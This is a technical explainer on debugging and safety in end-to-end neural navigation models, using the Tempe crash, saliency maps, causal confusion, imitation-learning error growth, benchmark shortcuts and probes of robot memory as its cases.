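# End-to-End Neural Models for Robot Navigation: Safety and Debugging When Errors Cannot Be Explained

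## End-to-end navigation models and the tracing of errors

An end-to-end navigation model is a single neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and speed commands. The older, modular design uses separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, which pass defined data from one to the next. Cars, delivery carts, warehouse trucks and household robots can use either design. Most of the public evidence comes from cars, which move fast and whose crashes are reported, so some of it may not apply to a robot that moves at walking pace and can simply stop.

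The difference between the designs matters most when a robot makes an error. A modular system produces intermediate results that an engineer can inspect. An end-to-end model may turn an image into a movement without producing any intermediate results that a person can read. If a car swerves, its developers then don't know why, and they have to repair and vouch for a model whose error they cannot explain.

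### From camera image to movement

Suppose a car is following a cyclist along a two-lane street. A delivery van is stopped half in the lane forty metres ahead. In a few seconds the cyclist will swing out to pass it, so a careful human driver would hang back.

A modular system processes the scene in a fixed series of stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Cameras, and often radar and lidar (ranging by laser), collect raw data. A localisation layer matches the data to a stored map to work out where on the street the car is. The perception module picks out objects and writes a record for each: bicycle, 15 metres ahead, 5 metres per second; van, 40 metres ahead, stationary. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, and in this scene it should forecast the swing to the left. The planner then chooses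 a trajectory, a path with timing, that slows the car behind the bicycle. Control turns the trajectory into brake pressure and a steering angle.

If the car crowds the cyclist instead, an engineer can check the records one by one. The list of objects may be missing the bicycle, the forecast may have predicted that the bicycle would ride straight into the back of the van, or the planner may have left half a metre of room where it should have left one and a half. Each fault needs a different repair, probably by a different team. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, counts this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular design.

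An end-to-end model starts from the same image, which to a computer is a grid of brightness values. The first layer of the network multiplies those values by stored weights, adds them up and passes on the results. Each later layer does much the same to the results of the one before, until the last layer outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Some of them must depend on the cyclist, or the car could not respond to her, but no single activation has to represent "bicycle", and none is labelled.

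The weights come from training. In imitation learning, the usual starting point, engineers run the network on recordings of human driving and compare its output with what the driver did. They use the error to compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each weight would have reduced the error. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the gradients flow from the output back to the raw input, so the intermediate representations can take whatever form best serves the whole driving task. Because nobody specifies that form, engineers can't look it up afterwards. When this car crowds the cyclist, the log contains an image, a steering angle and many unlabelled activations. The cause could be a missed bicycle, a bad forecast or a thin margin, and the log doesn't show which.

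### Why builders turned to end-to-end training

Tesla used to take an explicit, modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference, in remarks quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The company dropped that approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a car behind a cyclist has to weigh her unease against the delay to the drivers behind when deciding how long to wait before passing. Most people make this judgment without noticing, but a programmer has to write rules for it, and then more rules for a horse, a street sweeper and a child on a scooter. Nebot and Berrio Perez call this the long-tail problem, in which rare situations are effectively unlimited and engineers can spend years adding rules for cases that human drivers handle by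 intuition.

A second complaint is that the records modules pass to each other contain only fields that somebody chose in advance. If the record for a bicycle holds just a type, a position and a speed, it omits the rider's glance over her shoulder, and no improvement to the prediction module can recover it. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The modules also have different training targets. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that training may optimise a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with planning, while a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

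In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) measured how the lost information affects planning. Their planner normally reads a shared grid of internal features. They cut that connection and instead fed the planner output from the motion-prediction module, either as bounding boxes, the readable rectangles that mark where objects are, or as internal feature vectors, which no human can read. The planned paths had an average collision rate of 0.97 percent with the boxes and 0.14 percent with the vectors. Their average distance from the human driver's path was 1.10 metres with the boxes and 0.54 metres with the vectors. These differences are large enough to explain why engineers became dissatisfied with boxes. The test was open-loop, meaning that it scored each proposed path against a recording that does not react to it, so the figures compare designs but do not forecast crashes on a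 road.

Errors also accumulate between modules. If perception places the bicycle half a metre too far to the right, prediction starts from the wrong spot, and the planner relies on the resulting forecast as if it were correct. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists this accumulation, along with information loss, among the risks of training each part in isolation. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the same mechanism, but notes that a modular system makes the origin of an error easy to find. It reports that people in the industry speak of a "safety-explainability trade-off". The phrase is a label for a common opinion, not a measured law.

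### Designs between the two extremes

Many systems called "end-to-end" have internal structure between the camera input and the driving controls. Guan and colleagues complain that the term has become overloaded, and they call a system end-to-end if engineers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to outputs for a final driving action, trajectory or plan. This definition allows structure inside the network. In the Understanding AI article, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo likewise calls end-to-end a training strategy, not an architecture.

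Navigation systems range from separate networks, each trained for its own task and passing readable data to the next, to a single network that turns pixels into controls. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives conditional imitation learning as an example of the single network, which takes a camera image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" and outputs a driving action. UniAD, which Hu and colleagues built, falls between the two because it is a single network with extra readable outputs.

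UniAD first combines the images from several cameras into one grid of features seen from above. A tracking module then keeps a vector of numbers, called a query, for each road user, including the cyclist. A mapping module does the same for lanes and crossings. A motion module lets these queries interact and forecasts several possible trajectories for every road user, and an occupancy module predicts which areas of ground will be occupied at each future time step. The planner then combines a query for the car itself with a command (left, right or straight on) and produces a series of waypoints. Each module can output something a person can read, such as a box or a drawn forecast, but the modules mostly pass on queries, which might still contain information about the cyclist's glance over her shoulder.

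One readable result does act on the path. Before the car moves, UniAD replaces the proposed path τ̂ with the path τ that minimises

λ₁ ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The first term keeps the path close to the planner's proposal. The second sums a penalty D over the coming time steps t, where D grows as the path nears areas that the occupancy map Ô marks as occupied. The two λs weight the terms.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the intermediate tasks improved planning by training versions without them. A network trained only to plan had an average collision rate of 0.773 percent, compared with 0.430 percent for the full design. A version that shared one base among separate output heads, without passing queries between them, did worst, at 0.941 percent. The full design's structure therefore helped, but the scoring was crude. Weng and colleagues later found that it registered collisions at a rate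 of 0.38 percent even for the paths human drivers had driven, because it did not account for the car's heading and divided the ground into half-metre squares. Under their corrected scoring, the adjustment step appeared harmful, since removing it lowered UniAD's average collision rate from 0.40 to 0.16 percent. They also observed that the step often bent paths into zigzags near groups of objects.

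An engineer tracing a fault needs to know whether the robot's movement depended on a readable output. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the tracking module failed to detect objects but the planned path remained reasonable, presumably because the information reached the planner by another route. This helps safety but complicates debugging, because the planner may have had information about an object that is missing from the tracking display. PARA-Drive separates the planner further from these outputs. Its mapping, motion and occupancy modules help shape the shared features during training (without the occupancy task, the average collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 percent), but the planner runs without them afterward. Weng and colleagues can switch the modules off, which makes the system almost three times as fast as UniAD, and switch them back on for a display or safety check. Because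 the display comes from the same features as the plan, it is evidence of what information was available to the planner, but it does not prove which information the planner used.

### What an engineer needs after a failure

After a failure, an engineer needs to reproduce it, find its cause, fix it without creating new problems, and know which other situations would produce the same failure. The model's opacity hinders some of these tasks more than others.

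Reproducing a failure is the part of debugging that end-to-end models hinder least. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences, so anyone with the full sensor log and the exact software version can rerun the failure without understanding it. The log must cover the model's entire input, which for many current models includes several seconds of driving history. A recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier, because the other road users in it will not react.

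For its builders, the main disadvantage of an end-to-end model is the difficulty of locating the cause of an error. In a modular system, engineers can trace the error to the first record that is wrong. An end-to-end model has no such records, so they have to alter the input, for example by painting the van out of the image or shifting the cyclist to the right, and see whether the steering changes. This can show that the output depends on part of the image, but it does not readily show what role that part played in the computation. The dependence may also be a case of causal confusion, in which a model has learned to act on something that merely accompanies the right action.

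When developers find a fault in a hand-written rule, they can change that rule and then check the modules downstream. They usually repair an end-to-end model by training it further on examples of the situation that went wrong. This changes weights used in every other situation, so training a car not to crowd cyclists may also alter how it enters a roundabout. Atakishiyev and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Salay and others, also note that different training runs on the same data may give different results. Developers can guard against these problems by retesting widely. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers replaying fleet recordings through a candidate model before release and ranking its trajectories for safety and comfort. This catches new harm only in the situations that were recorded.

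Knowing which other situations share the fault is the hardest of the four requirements to meet with an opaque model. A written rule states when it applies, so engineers can identify every case it affects. With a neural network, they can only test samples, such as the same street at dusk, in rain, with a tricycle, or with a van of another colour. Passing twenty variants does not establish that the network will pass the twenty-first. A company that wants to put such a car on the road also has to convince others, usually with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Understanding AI notes that this is hard for a black box, and reports that Waymo keeps distinct modules inside its jointly trained system partly so that its engineers can test each one separately.

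Opacity does not in itself make a model unsafe. It limits what people can find out about the model, but safety depends on how often and how badly the machine hurts people. A network that nobody can interpret might drive for years with fewer crashes than the system it replaced, and a long enough record would be good evidence of this, at least for the conditions in which it drove. Engineers can also understand every step of a system that is dangerous, as they could with the self-driving test car that was the first to kill a pedestrian.

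### A traceable fault: the Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a main road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded sensor output to reconstruct what the modular system had computed in the last seconds before the crash. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

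| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
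| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; system starts a plan for gradual slowing |
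| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, about 350 feet away, but the system failed to keep a record of her movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual annex to the investigation, explains that the system forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, and discarded those positions whenever the class changed. The system therefore repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds as a new object that had never moved. When a label did hold for a moment, the goal was wrong, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal at all. Even the right label would not have been enough by itself, since the design gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing, and the system could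 forecast such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

The delayed braking was a separate decision by the developers. Uber worried about false alarms, so it made the system wait one second before braking hard, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. After that second, the system would brake up to those limits if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. With 1.2 seconds left, the limits alone left little chance of avoiding the crash, because braking that increases at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking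 during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other.

Investigators could also tell from the records that the car lost about six miles per hour before impact because it had begun to slow for a planned right turn at the next junction. An observer with only the video and the speed might have concluded that it was reacting weakly to the woman. The system started its plan for an emergency slowdown only 0.2 seconds before impact, and it is unclear from the data whether that plan took effect before the operator took the wheel. With an end-to-end model and no readable outputs, investigators would have had the same slight slowing to interpret, and little basis for deciding whether the network had missed the pedestrian or had detected her but not braked.

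Because the fault had been located, Uber could make specific repairs. It made the system keep an object's history when its label changed, added crossing outside a crosswalk to pedestrians' possible goals, removed the one-second suppression, and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it, which would have prevented the collision. The same trace also showed that the original software was dangerous around any object whose label kept changing and in any emergency that required braking beyond the limits.

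This is about as good as debugging gets, but it still has gaps. Uber ran the simulation itself. The new software also contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history. The evidence on whether the changes caused new harm is limited too. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the car in the crash had been travelling at 45. The trace showed that the label kept changing, but not what happened inside the perception module to cause this. The NTSB pointed to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

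The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact.

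All of this tracing came after the death. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained them for this. The rule that discarded the tracking history could have been found on any of those trips.

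## Early imitation-trained drivers and the wrong causes they learned

Two years before the Tempe crash, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA were testing a car whose steering left no such records. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that took the image from one front-facing camera and returned a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road, where the radius itself is infinite. The network had about 250,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and it controlled only the steering.

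It learned by imitating about 72 hours of human driving. The engineers kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in one lane, and they raised the share of curves so that the network would not just learn to go straight. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of correcting that mistake, and a network trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. NVIDIA therefore mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one. Their images look like the view from a car that has strayed, and the engineers paired each image with a steering command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

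On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the engineers assumed in their simulations, the human driver took over roughly once every five minutes. This was a striking result for a network trained on three days' worth of driving data. But the network was never explicitly trained to recognize lane markings, and Bojarski and colleagues concede that they could not cleanly separate the layers that pick out features from the layers that steer.

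### What a saliency map shows

To find out what the network was responding to, NVIDIA's engineers built a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the output. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The network's convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each spot. The method averages these responses within each layer to get one grid per layer. It takes the grid from the highest convolutional layer, which is the coarsest, stretches it to the size of the grid below and multiplies the two cell by cell. It repeats this with the product, layer by layer, until the grid is as large as the camera image. A pixel is bright only if its neighbourhood was active in every layer.

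The maps looked sensible because they highlighted lane markings, the bases of other cars, and the parked cars along a road without markings, but not a crosswalk's nearly horizontal line. To check whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering, the engineers shifted them sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin, and left the rest of the image in place. Across 200 images, this changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image did, and much more than shifting only the background.

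That is fairly good evidence about which pixels matter for keeping a lane, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. The map is computed only from the convolutional layers, not from the later layers that turn their output into a steering command. If someone reversed the sign of the final layer's weights, the car would steer left wherever it had steered right, but the map would not change. In the scene with the cyclist and the van, a bright patch on the cyclist could appear whether the network keeps clear of her or mistakes her for part of a parked car.

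Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The map did not change with guided backpropagation, a method that traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative contributions. With two other methods, the outline of the bird in a test picture stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Such a map can look convincing because edges tend to fall on the objects a person would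 consider important.

Adebayo and colleagues do not describe NVIDIA's method, and NVIDIA's sliding test is a more direct check than a good-looking picture because it measures the steering itself. Their verdict on particular methods is also open to dispute, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results depend on the task and that guided backpropagation passes when the task changes. Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a classifier whose maps do change. Still, no map deserves much trust until someone has altered the network or the image and checked the effect. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) warn that developers may choose after-the-fact explanations because they are persuasive.

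### The brake light on the dashboard

Sometimes a network learns to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both copy the recorded driver almost perfectly, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. This rule is nearly always right in the recordings, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. But when the network controls the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking.

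The two drivers are a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their tests on MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They trained networks with and without one extra input, the action that the expert had just taken. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks with this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the network without it, but played worse.

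Statistics on the recordings would not have identified the false cause. In MountainCar, the two inputs that caused the expert's action had 0.38 and 0.71 bits of mutual information with it. The previous action, which did not cause it, had 0.65 bits, so it looked more relevant than one of the true causes.

For driving, they reprint results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. The collision counts varied too much between runs to settle the matter alone, but the network without past positions also did better on distance and human interventions.

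The remedy in the paper is to treat every input as a suspect. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, too many to train a network for each. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to cover them all:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that switch each input on or off (⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry). G is random during training. The researchers then run the trained network with different settings of G, record the total reward of each run, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs are worth keeping. They can also query the expert about situations where the network's outputs differ most between settings. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen runs were enough to find the true causes. DAgger, an older method that relies on an expert's corrections, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens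 of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. On the Atari games, the test runs helped in all three and removed the handicap in two, but querying the expert did not work.

This method would be hard to use with a car. The wrong versions have to drive before anyone can see them fail, which is tolerable only in simulation. The method also needs inputs that each stand for one thing, and a camera image has no single number for "brake light". De Haan and colleagues compressed the Atari screens into 30 or 50 numbers to get around this. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the result got worse. They say they have validated the method only in simple, synthetic settings.

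### The car that never moves off

A saliency map would probably have shown that the model was relying on the brake light, since a bright patch on the dashboard would look out of place. It doesn't help when the misleading signal is a speed reading, which isn't part of the image.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found such a case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their networks received a camera image, a route command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car, for instance one at a red light, is almost always still stopped a moment later. The networks therefore linked low speed with no throttle, so the car would stop for a good reason and then stay stopped after the reason had gone. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and attribute a failed trip to it if the car stood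 still and used no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

As the training set grew from 2 to 100 hours, inertia accounted for more of the failures, and most of the best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours. Another hour of ordinary driving mostly adds examples of the common pattern, including stopped cars that stay stopped.

The network needs the speed input to judge whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and gave the network a second task, predicting the car's speed from the image. This pushes the shared layers to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54 to 56 percent,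 and some cars still got stuck.

The same experiments measured how much a model's driving can change when it is retrained with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks that differed only in their seed failed in different ways. One tended to hit other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason. Across twelve training runs, success in traffic varied by up to 42 percent. If a fault disappears after retraining, the change of seed may be the only reason.

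### How small errors add up

Even a network that has learned all the right causes makes occasional mistakes, and in driving a mistake changes what comes next. Suppose a trip consists of T decisions, and the network departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each, measured in situations that the expert met. If the mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as when a network sorts unrelated photographs, the expected number would be εT. But a car that has steered wrongly is now closer to the kerb, where the recorded driver seldom was, and the measured ε no longer applies. In the worst case it never recovers and every remaining decision goes wrong, at a cost of up to T. There are T chances to make the first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

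T × ε × T = εT²

Ross and Bagnell established this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT², since a trip of T decisions cannot contain more than T bad ones.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. Over one minute, T is 600. Isolated mistakes would add up to an average of 0.06 bad decisions, but the bound allows up to 36, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving. Over ten minutes, T is 6,000. Isolated mistakes would then average 0.6 bad decisions, while the bound rises a hundredfold to 3,600, or six minutes of bad driving.

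This is a worst case, and results on real roads are usually better because a car slightly off-centre can often steer back. Still, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that nobody can tighten the bound for plain imitation from the error rate alone. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that the gap can even grow by a constant factor at every step when actions are continuous, as steering angles are.

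DAgger, the classic remedy, has the network drive while an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game. NVIDIA's side cameras also provided examples of recovery, and were easier to use because they didn't require an expert on call.

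Researchers disagree about how distinct drift and causal confusion are. De Haan and colleagues argue that what looks like drift is often causal confusion, while others attribute the supposed confusion to drift. The distinction matters to engineers because side-camera images teach a car to return to its lane but would not stop it from relying on the brake light to decide when to brake.

### Good scores without cameras

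Tests on recordings can miss all of these faults. In a held-out recording, the brake light still accompanies braking and stopped cars still stay stopped. The car also never drifts, because the next frame shows where the human driver went, whatever the network proposed. Seeing the harm requires a closed-loop test, in which the network's actions determine what it sees next.

In 2023 two groups showed that open-loop scores can mean little. Both used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, that was then the benchmark for most published planners. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight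 on. Its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14 percent against 0.19 percent, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The command contained part of the answer, since it depended on where the human driver would be three seconds later, but without it the average distance was still only 0.35 metres.

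Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy". Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then examined the serious planners. They removed past positions from the toy's inputs, because a human driver had produced them, and called the result Ego-MLP. They also measured how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the next three seconds. "Own motion" means readings such as speed, acceleration and turning rate.

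| Planner | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP: own motion and command, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, without own motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, with own motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, with own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| The same VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
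| The same VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |

In 73.9 percent of the nuScenes dataset, the car is driving straight ahead, so a planner can usually carry on as before. Planners trained on such data learn this shortcut. When Li and colleagues fed the planner VAD blank images, its object detection dropped to zero, but its planned paths moved only nine centimetres further from the human driver's. They conclude that readings of the car's own motion dominate the plan.

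The conclusion is mostly fair, though the cameras did help, since VAD's collision rate rose by nearly two-thirds without them. Any planner that receives a false speed will plan badly, so sensitivity to speed is not a fault in itself. The result with blank images is more worrying, because if a planner scores about as well with them as with real ones, its score is not evidence that it would brake for a pedestrian.

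Measuring road-edge crossings also changes the ranking. Ego-MLP matches UniAD on collisions but crosses the road edge almost twice as often. UniAD's adjustment step, which Weng and colleagues had already found harmful, looks even worse on this measure. Li and colleagues found that it lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 percent.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) still defends open-loop tests, arguing that they are quick and meaningful and that the main problem is the choice of test scenes and measures. Harder scenes would make it more difficult for a blind model to score well, but they would still not show what happens after the car makes a mistake.

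### What newer planners do about the shortcut

Some recent designs restrict how the car's own motion can influence the plan. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) introduces AdaptiveAD, which has one branch that works from the scene and another that takes in the car's motion, and then combines the two. Based on tests on nuScenes, the paper reports that AdaptiveAD relies much less on the shortcut.

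In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) fed past motion and the route command into their planner only through a single vector, which then had to take in information from the image. To test whether it did, they recombined 9,000 images with different commands and motion histories and measured what made the planner's internal features vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation, less than the motion history (24.0 percent) or the command (26.1 percent). Combinations that involved the image added another 18.5 percent. These shares measure variation in the features and may not match each input's influence on the path. The evaluation was also entirely open-loop.

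*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes to measure directly what a planner's output depends on, because a low open-loop error reveals little about this. Closed-loop tests are now common in simulation and can rank the same planners differently from open-loop tests, but they also allow shortcuts. Many planners in CARLA receive target points along the route, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites evidence that they learn to steer by following these points, so some of the performance credited to a planner's design comes from the points.

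The carmaker Xiaomi trains and tests its driving models in a simulator that is itself a learned model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of its driving model ranked in the same order in the simulator as in real vehicles, both for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. This is a small sample from one company, but a comparison with real vehicles is the right kind of evidence, and few simulators have one.

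None of this solves the problem in general. Researchers found a "car ahead" feature inside one recent planner that affects its traffic-light scores. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists problems in robot arms that are related to the inertia problem, including controllers that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has so far needed its own fix or the costly help of an expert on call, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

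## What indoor navigation robots have learned, and how it is tested

Researchers found most of the wrong causes behind driving networks' decisions by changing the input or the training data and measuring the effect on the output. They have also examined the activations of networks that control slow indoor robots. These robots suit long series of trials because they can fail hundreds of times with only minor damage, such as scuffed walls.

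Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, followed a physical robot through 262 navigation episodes and examined what its network held in memory. The robot drove at no more than 0.7 metres per second, about half of walking pace, though they describe it as fast-moving. Its network turns camera images and other readings into movement commands. The network's memory is a list of numbers that it carries from each step to the next, and nobody specified what the list should contain.

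The network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that modelled how the real robot speeds up and turns. It tried out movements, and training made those that earned more reward more likely. It also learned a value function, which estimates how much more reward the robot will earn from its present situation. A network trained this way doesn't imitate recordings of a human driver, so it can't learn to follow the driver's brake light, but it can still learn other shortcuts.

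### Reading a robot's memory

A probe is a small, simple model that researchers train to read one quantity out of another network's activations. They leave the robot's network as it is, record its activations h over many episodes along with the true value of the quantity, such as the distance to the nearest wall, and fit

ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the estimated distance, and w and b are the probe's own weights. The researchers check the estimates on episodes they didn't use to fit the probe. The probe has to be simple because a large one might compute the distance itself from traces of the camera image, and the researchers would then learn little about the robot's network from the probe's success.

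In an earlier study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that could sense only their own changes of position and heading. The robots reached 95 percent of their goals in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls. They had no collision sensor, yet a linear probe of their memory detected with 98 percent accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was 96 percent accurate.

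Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the robot's memory. The overlap between the drawn and the real free space (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 32.5 percent. With the memory of an untrained network moved along the same routes, the overlap was only 12.5 percent, so most of the map came from what the robot had learned. But some of it came from the decoder, which tended to add a second, parallel wall when a robot had followed one wall, presumably because houses have corridors. An engineer who finds a wall in such a drawing therefore can't be sure that the robot's memory contained it.

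The same researchers found no convincing maps in the memory of robots with depth cameras. They suspect that a camera lets a network use simpler solutions. This left open whether a physical robot that can see would build a map.

Janny and colleagues found that their robot's memory held parts of the scene's layout and information from its exploration. A robot with momentum doesn't respond to a command immediately, so its network has to predict where it will be a moment later. The researchers tested whether the network could do this without new sensor readings, and how it combined its predictions with the readings it received. They concluded that it had learned a realistic model of the robot's dynamics. They also found evidence of a plan, but it was only somewhat precise and covered only a limited stretch ahead. The value function was related to planning over longer stretches.

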